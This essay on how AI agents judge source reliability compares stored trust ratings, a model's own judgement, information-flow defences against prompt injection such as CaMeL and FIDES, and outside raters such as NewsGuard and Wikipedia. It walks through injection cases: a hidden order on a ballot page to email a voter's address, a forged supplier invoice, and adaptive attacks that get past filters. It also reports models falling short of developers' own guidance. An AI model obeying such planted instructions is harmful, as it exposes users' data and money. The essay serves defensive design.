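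The agent must also decide which field a claim belongs to. If software measured the tumours in a drug trial, the claim belongs to both fields, and choosing between 95% and 55% takes judgement, though the agent can at least log which field it chose. Looking up ratings is easier. A full record like the one for Marlow Votes is about a hundred words long, so attaching one to each of the 43 or so links that ChatGPT's search engine returns would add over 4,000 words for the model to read. Attaching only the field, score and number of checks would add a few hundred.

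Some systems assess a source's standing only when they need it. Chua describes a newsroom system by Florent Daudens in which AI agents look for the authoritative voices in a field and check an assertion against the speaker's position among them. Nobody has to maintain a file of ratings, but the agent must repeat the research for each question unless it saves the results, which would mean keeping ratings after all.

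Even accurate ratings by field describe the journal rather than the individual article, and dividing the ratings more finely would not change that. A rating of 55% means that nearly half of the journal's claims in that field are wrong, but a model that reads the paper can check whether the team tested its software on images from a second hospital. Experiments covered later suggest that models already favour different sources on different topics, though they could still favour the wrong ones.

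### Pages without a record

Most pages an agent could encounter have no record. A rating system could still grade them explicitly as "unknown", like the Admiralty system's F, which takes almost no storage.

The agent still has to decide how to treat a page from an unknown site. Ignoring unknown sites would exclude honest new ones, but treating them as average would let a propagandist with a bad record buy a new domain and start again. Reviewers could estimate how reliable unrated pages are by drawing 200 at random from those the agent used and checking one claim on each. If about three quarters of the claims were true, the estimate would be accurate to within about six percentage points, and repeating the check every few months would take little work. But the average would combine county offices with content farms and describe neither accurately, just as 87% described neither half of the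 journal.

When a page is unrated, the agent falls back on the model's judgement, and supporters of ratings have to accept this for most of the web. The gap in ratings is probably smaller for the pages that agents use. Amani and colleagues found that the sites agents cite tend to be more popular than the search results as a whole. Ratings for a few thousand sites might therefore cover a good share of citations, though they would be much less likely to cover Marlow County.

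### Old names and new sites

Chua's complaint that approved lists favour established brands applies to stored scores too, although she allows that favouring them "may not be a bad thing". A site that has published for thirty years has at least had time for others to catch its errors. But the advantage grows, because agents cite sites with good ratings, reviewers check the sites that agents cite, and more checks make the ratings more certain. If a cautious developer ranked sites by the lower end of their ratings' uncertainty intervals, Marlow Votes, with 40 checks, would rank well above a newcomer with ten, although both have been right 90% of the time.

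Reviewers can counter this by reserving some of their checks, perhaps one in ten, for sources with little or no record. That should work as long as somebody pays to check sites that few people ask about.

Expiry dates deal with the opposite problem, a newspaper that keeps its old score after dismissing its science reporters. But if each of the 150,000 ratings lapsed after a year, reviewers would have to renew about 410 a day. They would be tempted to skip the small sites first, which would return those sites to "unknown" and strengthen the established names. A developer who adopts expiry dates therefore needs the reserved checks as well.

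Leaving trust to the model doesn't remove the bias towards established outlets, as the Llama model's low rating for Good Day Temple shows. A model's training data probably covered the New York Times far more than any newspaper in Kathmandu. The model might still do well on a local question if it can read Nepali and identify which outlet had a reporter at the meeting. But this bias in explicit ratings is a poor reason to prefer implicit trust, because the model is likely to have the same bias and nobody can look it up.

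### What a decimal point suggests

A score of 0.87 looks like a measurement, and people may rely on it without asking how many claims it is based on. The best reply is to show the interval and the number of checks beside the score, which adds very little work to each rating. Replacing numbers with words would not help much, because Samet's captains interpreted the same words so differently.

Stating the uncertainty only partly solves the problem. The interval doesn't account for claims the reviewers misjudged, a change of editor, or a mix of subjects like the journal's. The agent might also ignore the interval and treat 0.90 from ten checks the same as 0.90 from 400. A developer can test for this fairly easily by changing the number of checks in the record and seeing whether the agent's answers differ.

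Implicit trust can also make readers overconfident. A model that keeps no scores can still tell a voter, without qualification, that the deadline is October 27, and she will probably be more certain of the date than if she had seen a rating of "0.90, from 40 checks".

### Checking the judgement

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that relying on judgement comes "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability". They think rules make most sense when errors are severe enough that predictability becomes critical, when individual judgement may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would give people a reason to manipulate the model. Trust in sources can meet all three conditions. A wrong drug dose can kill, chatbots have repeated errors from a one-person election site, and propagandists gain from any page that models will cite. Even without ratings, some models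 resist manipulated pages, which slightly weakens the case for rules. But Anthropic's own criteria seem to favour written rules about sources in fields like medicine and voting.

When a developer relies on the model's judgement, the only way to find out how the model weighs its sources is to test it, because models don't always follow published guidance. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' own guidance. Even with the developers' own models as judges, it found compliance gaps of up to 20%. Anthropic also warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

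"Appropriate skepticism" is especially hard to test because the tester must first decide which websites are unreliable, and on which subjects, which amounts to making a set of trust ratings. A developer who keeps such ratings out of the agent will still have to produce some of them for testing, and will have to repeat the tests with every new model. A test of 400 questions would show how often the model prefers the better source, to within about five percentage points, but not why it told one voter in Marlow County that her deadline was October 27.

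## The case for limiting what outside content can do

Written ratings and the model's own judgement are both meant to help the agent believe the right pages. Many security engineers assume that the agent will sometimes believe the wrong page anyway, so they design the surrounding software to limit the harm. They decide in advance which actions outside content may influence, without estimating how honest a source is, and enforce the decision with ordinary program code.

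The main reason supporters give for limiting what outside content can do is that attackers look for exceptions. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that a filter that catches 99% of injections is useless because attackers will find the other 1% ("in application security 99% is a failing grade"). Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten published defences against attacks that adapted to earlier failures. One of them, a filter called PIGuard, had stopped every attack in a standard test on GPT-4o-mini, but 28% succeeded once the attacks could adapt.

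### Label, propagate, check

The usual method is information-flow control, which computer scientists developed decades before language models. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes how it works for agents:

1. Label. The software marks each piece of data when it enters. An integrity label is "trusted" (T) or "untrusted" (U), depending on whether an outsider could have written or altered the data. A confidentiality label lists who may read it.
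2. Propagate. Anything the agent derives from labelled data takes the most restrictive label among its inputs. If z comes from x and y, its label is ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y), where T ⊔ U = U. If Alice and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carol another, only Bob may read a summary of both.
3. Check. Before each tool call, a fixed rule compares the labels with what the tool accepts. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks a person.

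No language model takes part in the check, so persuasive wording has no effect on it. For example, the ballot page contains a hidden order to email the voter's home address to a stranger. The software marks the page as untrusted, along with everything the agent writes after reading it. If the email tool accepts only trusted requests, the software blocks the message. The check works even on pages that nobody has rated, which is a large advantage when most pages have no record.

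But the county's honest page is untrusted too, so after reading it, the agent couldn't send even an email that the voter had asked for. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted injections. An agent running GPT-4o completed 98.8% of the banking tasks without label checks and 37.5% with them. CaMeL and FIDES, the two best-known systems of this kind, try to recover some of the lost tasks by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

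### CaMeL

Google DeepMind published CaMeL in 2025, building on Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A privileged model sees the user's request but no outside content, and writes a short program to carry it out. A quarantined model reads the outside content but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it.

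For the voter in Marlow County, the program would search for the ballot deadline, have the quarantined model extract the date, and create a reminder. The hidden order would reach only the quarantined model, which can't send email, and the program has no email step.

Willison credits the CaMeL paper with finding a gap in his original design. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in meeting notes. Someone who has tampered with the notes can't add a step to the plan, but may be able to change the address. CaMeL therefore records that the address came from the notes, and a rule can require the user's approval before anything goes to an unknown recipient.

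The central guarantee is control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this to mean that the agent can follow only a plan that depends on the user's request and other trusted information. Outside data may determine which branch of the plan the agent takes, but can't add a new branch.

CaMeL has done very well against attacks in tests, but agents using it complete many fewer ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, ran CaMeL's released code on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the competing system completed 59. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective overall of their ten defences, but it also caused the largest drop in completed ordinary tasks on four of five models. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues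 measured an average loss in task completion of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Most of the failures occurred because the privileged model has to commit to a plan before it sees any data. If the county's page linked to a separate notice with the deadline, an ordinary agent would open the notice, but a CaMeL agent could do so only if its program had allowed for that. Stronger models are probably better at anticipating such cases.

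Two extensions from 2026 address other weaknesses. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that a team of agents can be vulnerable even when CaMeL protects each one, because one agent may pass outside text to another as part of an instruction. Their multi-CaMeL sends instructions and outside data through separate channels. In their tests, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Older models account for most of the 12.9%. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none succeeded against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn, however, that stronger, adaptive attacks have succeeded against every frontier model in a large public competition.

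*CaMeLoT* checks the whole plan before the agent runs any of it. If some path through the plan would break a rule, the system reports that path to the privileged model, which can try to repair the plan. This avoids running a long task that would fail at the last step, but the check sometimes rejects safe plans.

### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model choose each action after seeing the result of the last one. When a tool returns untrusted data, the software stores it and shows the planner a placeholder. The planner can pass the placeholder to another tool, ask a quarantined model about the contents, or open it and accept the restrictions that follow. The developer can also limit the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, which leaves almost no room for an injected instruction, and let that answer influence an action.

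For GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed and the number of attacks that Costa and colleagues judged successful after inspecting them by hand.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging | Average | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% | 152 |
| Label checks only | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% | 0 |
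| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% | 0 |

FIDES recovered only a small part of the loss with GPT-4o, partly because the model often confused the placeholders. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such comparisons are unfair to label systems. Many real products ask a person to approve every consequential action, yet the benchmarks treat the unprotected agent as if it worked alone. In their tests with o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks without needing any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for PRUDENTIA, their successor to FIDES.

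PRUDENTIA gives the planner the labels and rules in advance so it can avoid plans that would need approval. It can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of data. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

The guarantees have conditions. FIDES tracks data that passes directly from one place to another, but an observer might still infer a secret from which tools the agent calls. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proposes a stronger guarantee that covers such leaks. Both CaMeL and FIDES assume that tools can be trusted, so anyone who installs tools from strangers faces a separate problem.

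These designs also make agents process more tokens (units of text). *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts them to agents that operate a computer screen. The version based on CaMeL added 1.88 times the tokens that an unprotected agent used. The version based on FIDES added 29.6 times the unprotected agent's total, because it sent the full history to the planner at every step.

Developers can already try FIDES, which Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May as an experimental part of the company's Agent Framework. In that release, the software treats data from unlabeled tools as trusted, so a developer who forgets to label a tool could remove the protection without anyone noticing.

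### Paying an invoice

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to pay the invoice that a paper supplier emailed this morning. The invoice is for $5,000 and gives a bank account number. Ma and colleagues use a similar request, to pay the bill in a file, as an example of a task where the user names the action but leaves the details to outside content. Such requests are normal, since people use agents to avoid typing out the details.

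Nikolaou and colleagues give a rule that fits this case:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path the plan could take", and "tainted" means derived from an untrusted source. The agent may never send money if the recipient or the amount is tainted. A plan that copies both from the email fails the check. The agent could instead take the account number from the company's own supplier records and the amount from its purchase order, both of which are trusted. If it has neither, it must ask the bookkeeper.

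Suppose the developer replaces the rule with a trust rating, and the agent pays any supplier rated 0.9 or higher without asking first. This supplier qualifies because 36 of its last 40 invoices were correct. If a tenth of its invoices are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong payment in the next 20 is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If 99% of its invoices were correct, the chance would still be 18%.

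A far higher threshold would not help much either. If checking an invoice takes a dollar of the bookkeeper's time and a wrong payment loses $5,000, skipping the check makes sense only when the chance of error is below one in 5,000. To establish that with 95% confidence, the company would need about 15,000 consecutive invoices without an error, and few suppliers will ever send that many.

Even 15,000 correct invoices from a supplier would be poor evidence about a fraudulent one that someone else wrote. An attacker who breaks into the supplier's mailbox can send an invoice with a new account number, and the agent will apply the rating that the supplier earned. A higher rating would also make the mailbox a more attractive target.

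The label rule has its own weakness, because it relies on the bookkeeper to notice a forged payment. The CaMeL paper, which Willison quotes, lists user fatigue among the system's limitations, along with the work of writing and maintaining the rules. A bookkeeper who approves forty payments a day may well approve the forged one. The request for approval should at least show that the account number came from an email and differs from the one on file. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of such requests to future work, although much of the practical protection depends on it.

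### Obeying a page and believing it

Labels work well for keeping a page from directing the agent's actions, but they have very little effect on whether the agent believes the page's claims.

Nikolaou and colleagues write that under CaMeL, an injection "can only alter the value bound to a variable". For the voter in Marlow County, that variable is the ballot deadline, and the wrong value could keep her from voting. This can happen without an attack. The two pages with conflicting deadlines are both untrusted, and the agent can create a reminder for either date without breaking a rule.

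A "trusted" label doesn't indicate whether something is true, and neither does the word "untrusted" in OpenAI's 2024 guidance. Microsoft worked with GitHub, a site where programmers share code, on labels that mark files from private projects as trusted and files from public ones as untrusted. Such labels would mark an outdated price list in a private project as trusted and a stranger's accurate bug report as untrusted.

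Benchmarks can hide this limit. Costa and colleagues removed some cases from their count of successful attacks in which the text of an answer changed but the agent's actions didn't. That is reasonable when testing whether attackers can take control of an agent, but someone who asked a question receives only the text. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that false data that didn't change the agent's plan still succeeded in 23.1% of cases against CaMeL in its normal mode.

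A developer could also block untrusted data from reaching the answer, but then the agent couldn't use the web to answer questions. Microsoft tells developers they can do without FIDES when the worst case is "a wrong answer, not a wrong action". For a chatbot that answers election questions, a wrong answer is the main danger. The Ballot Brief misled chatbots with ordinary factual errors, and label checks on the chatbots' actions would not have stopped any of those errors.

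### Using labels and ratings together

An agent could use both labels to limit its actions and ratings to help it decide what to believe. In the ballot example, it would extract a date from each page, use the ratings and any other evidence to choose October 27, and keep the date marked as untrusted. The calendar would accept an untrusted date, but the email tool would not. If the ratings were wrong, the voter would get a wrong reminder, but her address would stay private.

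Labels could also help an agent apply its ratings. Costa and colleagues note that an integrity label can list everyone who might have written a piece of data, instead of only marking it trusted or untrusted. The label on a summary of three websites would then name all three, and the agent or an overseer could look up the record of each. The list would include sources that did not really affect the summary, and in a long task it could grow until it was useless. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion, where every piece of data ends up with every label.

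Combining ratings with labels is dangerous if a good rating can remove a label. Labels block so many legitimate tasks that a developer might decide to treat any site rated above 0.9 as trusted. A reader's comment or a hacked page on that site could then direct the agent's actions, and the guarantee would be no stronger than the rating. Costa and colleagues similarly warn against upgrading a document because an injection detector found nothing wrong with it.

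Some grounds for relaxing a label are safer than a rating. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a digital signature on technical documentation might justify narrower restrictions. Unlike a rating, a signature is evidence about the particular document. PRUDENTIA's endorsements also apply to one item at a time, though they depend on the user reading it. FIDES's yes-or-no answers limit how much an outsider can influence, but a single wrong answer can still do damage if the question is whether to pay an invoice. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists principled rules for relaxing labels among the unsolved problems.

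A rating can safely make the rules stricter. The agent could ask the voter to confirm any reminder based on a poorly rated site, even though the labels would allow it. If the rating were unfair, she would lose only a few seconds, and no page would gain any power over the agent.

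## The case for ratings kept by outside bodies

Supporters of outside ratings would have every agent consult organisations that publicly rate publishers instead of keeping its own ratings.

The main advantage of an outside body is that it can pool evidence from many companies. Suppose ten AI companies each check four claims from Marlow Votes, and 36 of the 40 turn out to be true. Using the same 95% interval as before, a company that found all four claims true could conclude only that more than about 51% of the site's claims are true. One that found three of four true would have a range from 30% to 95%. Pooling all 40 checks narrows the range to between 77% and 96%.

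Pooling also saves work. Checking 40 claims from each of 36,000 sources would take 1.44 million checks, and ten companies working separately would need ten times as many. Pooling also helps against organised deception. Chua mentions the Pravda network, a collection of sites that published millions of stories designed for language models to absorb. Once one researcher has shown that the sites are connected, a shared list can flag all of them for every agent.

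Publishers would also have a single place to appeal. The owner of The Ballot Brief would struggle to keep track of separate ratings at OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, but could dispute one public rating. A fair hearing would still depend on the rater.

### NewsGuard's nine criteria

NewsGuard is a company whose journalists have rated news sites since 2018. Its *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026, sets out nine criteria worth 100 points in total.

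| Criterion | Points | One reason a site might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 | Visitors risk being misled on important topics |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 | Regularly quotes clearly false claims without saying they are false |
| Corrects errors | 12.5 | No evidence of at least one correction a year |
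| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 | News stories frequently contain opinionated language |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 | Headlines frequently do not match the articles |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 | Does not clearly identify its owner |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 | Runs promotional articles among the news without clear labels |
| Reveals who is in charge | 5 | Names nobody responsible for editorial decisions |
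| Names its authors | 5 | Rarely credits articles to a named person |

A site passes or fails each criterion, with no partial credit. NewsGuard acknowledges that this can make scores less precise, but says partial credit isn't feasible when people have to rate thousands of sites. It calls sites that score below 60 unreliable, those from 60 to 74 "credible with exceptions", and those from 75 to 99 "generally credible".

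An agent should not read a 90 from NewsGuard as it would read the 0.90 in the sample record for Marlow Votes, because NewsGuard's score is not the share of a site's claims that are true. A professional site in a dangerous country can lose five points for keeping its reporters' names secret. A site that failed only the criterion on false content would score 78 and count as generally credible. It would probably fail the second criterion as well, but would still have 60 points, just enough to avoid the "unreliable" label. An honest site with careless headlines and no corrections would score 77.5. An agent needs the result for each criterion, because from the totals alone it could hardly tell this honest site from the one that scored 78 with false content.

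None of the criteria concerns a site's age or staff size, so Marlow Votes could score 100 with its single editor. But Chua's proposed steps would count against the site.

To produce a rating, a NewsGuard analyst examines the site and drafts a "Nutrition Label" that explains the result for each criterion and gives examples. If the site seems likely to fail any criterion, the analyst contacts the publisher for comment. At least one senior editor and both chief executives review the label before publication. The published label names the people who worked on it and includes relevant comments from the publisher. The publisher can also file a longer complaint, which NewsGuard will post and link from the label. NewsGuard updates its ratings periodically and says that more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices after dealing with its analysts.

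The labels are largely auditable by the standard set out earlier, because a reader can look up the examples and disagree with them. But a publisher has to appeal to the company that made the rating, and if it loses, it can only have its objection displayed.

### From browser icons to chatbots

NewsGuard first sold its data to advertisers, among others. It began offering its ratings to AI companies in February 2023, in a format that software can read, according to *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* (Sibarium, 2026). NewsGuard suggested using them during supervised learning, a stage of training in which developers show a model the kind of output they want. NewsGuard's *Global Leader in Information Reliability* lists "top AI companies" among the users of its data but does not name them in its general description.

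Training a model on the ratings would undo much of the benefit of publishing them, because training would turn the scores into implicit trust. If a publisher won an appeal, the score on NewsGuard's site would change, but the model would not change until the developer trained it again. An agent that looks up the current rating for each question would use the corrected score.

In May 2026, NewsGuard upgraded its browser extension to show its ratings beside the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite (NewsGuard, 2026). If ChatGPT cites TASS, the Russian state news agency, a subscriber sees a score of 15 out of 100. The extension doesn't change the chatbot's answer, and it can't flag a page that the chatbot used but didn't cite.

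The second product is a chatbot, NewsGuard AI, that answers only from sources the company rates as generally reliable. At the launch in June, NewsGuard (2026) said these made up about 12,000 of the 36,000 sources it had rated and included local government sites, think tanks and single-author newsletters. By late September, the service had expanded to the UK, France, Italy, Germany and Austria, according to Abu-Fadel's *NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries* (2026).

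NewsGuard promises that with this design, no hoaxes from Russian or Chinese disinformation networks will "infect" the chatbot's answers. A list of reliable publishers can make such hoaxes less likely to appear, but reliable publishers sometimes repeat false stories, and the model can misread a true one. NewsGuard tries to catch these errors by also checking answers against a catalogue of 64,000 instances of false claims.

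It is also unclear how much ordinary chatbots need the help. NewsGuard announced in May that leading chatbots repeated false claims on controversial news topics 28.79% of the time, and in June it put the rate at 35%. The company sells a remedy for this problem. Its prompts also concern false claims already circulating, so neither figure is an error rate for ordinary questions. In August, NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. A more useful test would give the same model the same questions with and without NewsGuard's list.

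The chatbot also gives NewsGuard a new conflict of interest. NewsGuard shares the chatbot's revenue equally with the publishers cited in its answers, and some publishers also earn half of the subscription fees from readers they bring in. A rating of 60 instead of 59 could be worth money to a publisher, and NewsGuard earns more if popular publishers stay on the list. The company announced these terms, but an agent that used its ratings would still be relying on a business partner of many of the sites.

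### Wikipedia's list of perennial sources

The English Wikipedia has a very different system, run by volunteers who argue in public. Its list of "perennial sources" covers publications whose reliability the editors have repeatedly debated. A source normally qualifies after two significant discussions, or after one formal request for comment on the site's noticeboard for reliable sources. The list sorts sources into categories rather than giving them scores.

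| Category | What it means for an editor |
|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Normally fine to cite in its areas of expertise |
| No consensus | Depends on the context and the claim |
| Generally unreliable | Normally avoid, except in limited cases such as a source's statements about itself |
| Deprecated | Avoid with few exceptions; the software may warn an editor who tries to cite it |
| Blacklisted | The software blocks new links, usually because of spam or other abuse |

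Any editor can start a discussion. In a formal request for comment, participants argue for a category. An editor who took no part usually closes the debate, judging the arguments by Wikipedia's policies instead of just counting votes. The entry then summarises the outcome and links to the discussions behind it. Editors can reopen the question, and the list marks entries whose last discussion is more than four years old.

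An entry can cover part of a publisher. Editors have given Fox News separate entries for politics and science, for other news, and for talk shows. The medical journal in the earlier example needed this kind of division. It takes little work, because editors divide a source only when they disagree about part of it. NewsGuard gives a source the same total score whatever the question.

This method has limited coverage because a source that nobody has argued about has no entry. Wikipedia tells editors not to infer anything from a source's absence. An agent that searched the list for Marlow Votes would find nothing and would have to decide for itself whether to trust it.

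The list's effect on Wikipedia's citations is hard to isolate. Baigutanova and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia*, found that the share of references to non-authoritative sources had stayed below 1% over the years, which is low for a site that anyone can edit. They attribute this to the community's efforts to remove such references. But editors also remove bad references for reasons unrelated to the list, and because the share was low throughout, a before-and-after comparison would show little. The result also depends on volunteers who enforce the list's categories, and an agent that only had access to the list might ignore it.

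### How far the raters agree

In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of expert ratings and found that they generally correlated highly. This matters because if raters disagreed widely, an agent's view of a publisher would depend mostly on which list its developer had bought. Lin and colleagues then combined the sets into one covering 11,520 domains, filling the gaps statistically. Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets* presents later research on NewsGuard as adding to Lin and colleagues' result.

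The agreement makes it unlikely that any of these ratings is one company's whim. The agreement is weaker evidence that the ratings are accurate, because the raters may reward the same visible practices, such as a corrections page, and may read each other's work. A high correlation can also come mostly from easy cases. Any competent rater will put Reuters above a site that sells miracle cures, and enough such pairs will produce a high correlation even if the raters disagree about everything in between. An agent choosing between two middling local sites needs to know how well the raters agree on those sites.

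Two raters could also rank every site identically but set different cut-offs, so that one approves twice as many sites as the other. NewsGuard used to show a green mark for scores of 60 or more and a red one for lower scores. It switched to exact scores because they are more nuanced, as its *Note to Users* explains. Its chatbot uses a cut-off again, because a source is either available to the model or not.

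### Who decides?

American conservatives have accused both systems of political bias. Sibarium's main example is that NewsGuard rates China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, more than twice as reliable as Newsmax, a conservative American channel. In 2025, Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger called for the site to abolish its source blacklists. Senator Ted Cruz complained to the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, that the perennial sources list favours left-leaning outlets. Wikipedia's editors can reply that the arguments are public and that anyone may reopen them. That answers concerns about procedure well, but a critic who thinks the editors lean left will expect a new discussion to reach the same result.

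NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical, since there is no liberal or conservative way to publish corrections. This is convincing for corrections and the four transparency criteria, together worth 37.5 points. The other 62.5 points depend more on judgement, such as whether a story is egregiously misleading or its language opinionated. A site with only the 37.5 points falls in the lowest band, so passing depends on the more debatable criteria.

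The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, reports that the sites missing from NewsGuard's database do not lean systematically towards any ideology. But American sources, particularly right-leaning ones, score lower than sources from other countries. Lühring, one of the researchers, explains that small partisan sites tend to lack the editorial practices and transparency that NewsGuard rewards. This explains the low scores if one accepts NewsGuard's criteria, but critics dispute both the criteria and how NewsGuard applies them.

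A better test would compare left-leaning and right-leaning sites with the same score. If checkers who couldn't see the sites' names found far fewer false claims on the right-leaning ones, NewsGuard would be marking those sites down unfairly. The test would narrow the question of who decides but not remove it, because someone would still have to choose the claims and the checkers.

### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

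The charge of bias became a legal dispute in 2025. In November 2024, Andrew Ferguson had written that NewsGuard "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. He is now chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law. In May 2025, the FTC demanded extensive records about NewsGuard's ratings, going back to 2018. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages before asking the agency to withdraw the demand, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*.

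The FTC also acted against NewsGuard's potential customers. In September 2025, it approved a merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and IPG on conditions that, NewsGuard says, effectively bar Omnicom from using its ratings. In April 2026, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu accepted similar orders, which prevent them from steering advertisers' money according to views about the truth of news reporting or adherence to journalistic standards, unless an advertiser explicitly asks. With a later order against Havas, the FTC has now bound the six largest advertising agencies.

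The FTC's theory is about competition. It alleges that the agencies colluded on common "brand safety" standards, which insulated them from competing with each other and cut off revenue for disfavoured political views. NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Gordon Crovitz, answered in a statement carried by MediaPost, an advertising trade publication, that NewsGuard does not work with the agencies that signed in April. He blamed lobbying by Newsmax, which he said is upset that it scores well below Fox News. (The gap between two conservative channels is also some evidence against a simple political bias.)

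In February 2026, NewsGuard sued the FTC, arguing that the agency was punishing it for its journalism in violation of the First Amendment. NewsGuard (2026) quotes a Supreme Court opinion that it is not the government's role to decide the right balance of private expression. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026) argues more bluntly that a reliability rating is an opinion and therefore protected speech.

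The FTC dropped its demand for records in April, saying that the new settlements had made it unnecessary. A judge then refused to block the agency's actions for the time being because, according to a lawyer for NewsGuard, the company had not shown irreparable harm. In August 2025, a different judge had blocked a similar demand to Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, after finding that it was probably retaliation, and the FTC appealed (Chen and Moore, 2025, *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*).

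NewsGuard appealed too. At the hearing on October 6, 2026, its lawyer argued that the First Amendment restrains the government and protects private parties, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges asked him what harm NewsGuard had suffered. By early December, there was no sign of a ruling.

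The orders cover advertising agencies, not AI companies, but a regulator could make a similar argument against several AI companies that agreed to use one list of approved publishers. A company that chose a rater on its own would be safer. The dispute also shows that an outside rater can be easier to pressure than many agents that keep their own ratings, because a government that dislikes the ratings can target one company and its customers.

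### When many agents share one list

Sharing one list of approved sites concentrates agents' mistakes without changing their average number. Suppose any list wrongly approves 5% of unreliable sites. If 100 agents each keep an independent list, about five of them will trust any particular unreliable site. If they all share one list, all 100 will trust one unreliable site in twenty, and none will trust the rest.

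A shared list is easier to correct, because one correction fixes all 100 agents, provided they fetch the new version, while separate lists would need about five corrections. However, separate lists make errors easier to find. If five agents cite a site and 95 avoid it, an overseer has a reason to look into it, whereas a mistake that every agent shares produces no disagreement. A shared list also gives a propagandist a single set of public criteria to satisfy.

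The same applies to sites that the list wrongly leaves out. If one developer's agent ignores Marlow Votes, voters can still find the site through other agents. But if every agent uses a list like the one behind NewsGuard's chatbot, none of them will lead voters to the site, and it might never attract enough readers for anyone to rate it.

NewsGuard says its ratings cover sources that account for more than 95% of engagement, which suggests that few sites would be in this position. But engagement measures what people read and share, while agents also read pages that hardly anyone visits. The Ballot Brief, for example, was obscure until chatbots began to cite it. A rater that serves agents should probably choose its next sites from the pages agents fetch, which would require AI companies to share records of those pages.

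### Lists chosen by the user, and competing raters

Letting users decide for themselves which sources to trust is one way to avoid the argument over who decides. In *Modeling trust on the AI-slop web*, van Stegeren (2026), an engineer who advises AI companies, describes trying this. She had found that language models would write a "critical review" of a product using only marketing pages. The search engine Kagi lets users promote or demote individual domains, but she trusts hundreds, too many to enter by hand. Exa, a search engine built for language models, can restrict a search to as many as 2,000 domains.

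She now plans to build a search engine that starts from bloggers she trusts and extends some of that trust to the pages they link to. She acknowledges that a link is only weak evidence of endorsement. Her approach suits an expert who can recognise good work in her field. The voter in Marlow County has no such list of trusted sources on ballot deadlines. People who choose their own sources may also choose the ones that agree with them.

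Competing raters are a compromise, since a user or developer can pick a rater instead of judging thousands of sites. An agent could also consult several. If three raters each wrongly approved 5% of unreliable sites and their mistakes were independent, a majority would approve only about 0.7%. But raters who agree as closely as those in Lin and colleagues' comparison probably share some mistakes. If all three wrongly approved the same 2% of unreliable sites, the majority would approve at least 2%, and adding more raters who made the same mistakes would not help.

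An agent would learn more from adding a rater with a different method than from adding another checklist. NewsGuard mostly examines a publisher's practices, Wikipedia's editors debate the publisher's record, and Forethought's proposed tracker would check a sample of claims. The agent should keep their findings side by side instead of averaging them. If NewsGuard gave Marlow Votes 87.5 because the site never publishes corrections, and 36 of 40 sampled claims (90%) were true, an average of about 89 would hide that the site is usually right but can't be relied on to correct a wrong deadline.

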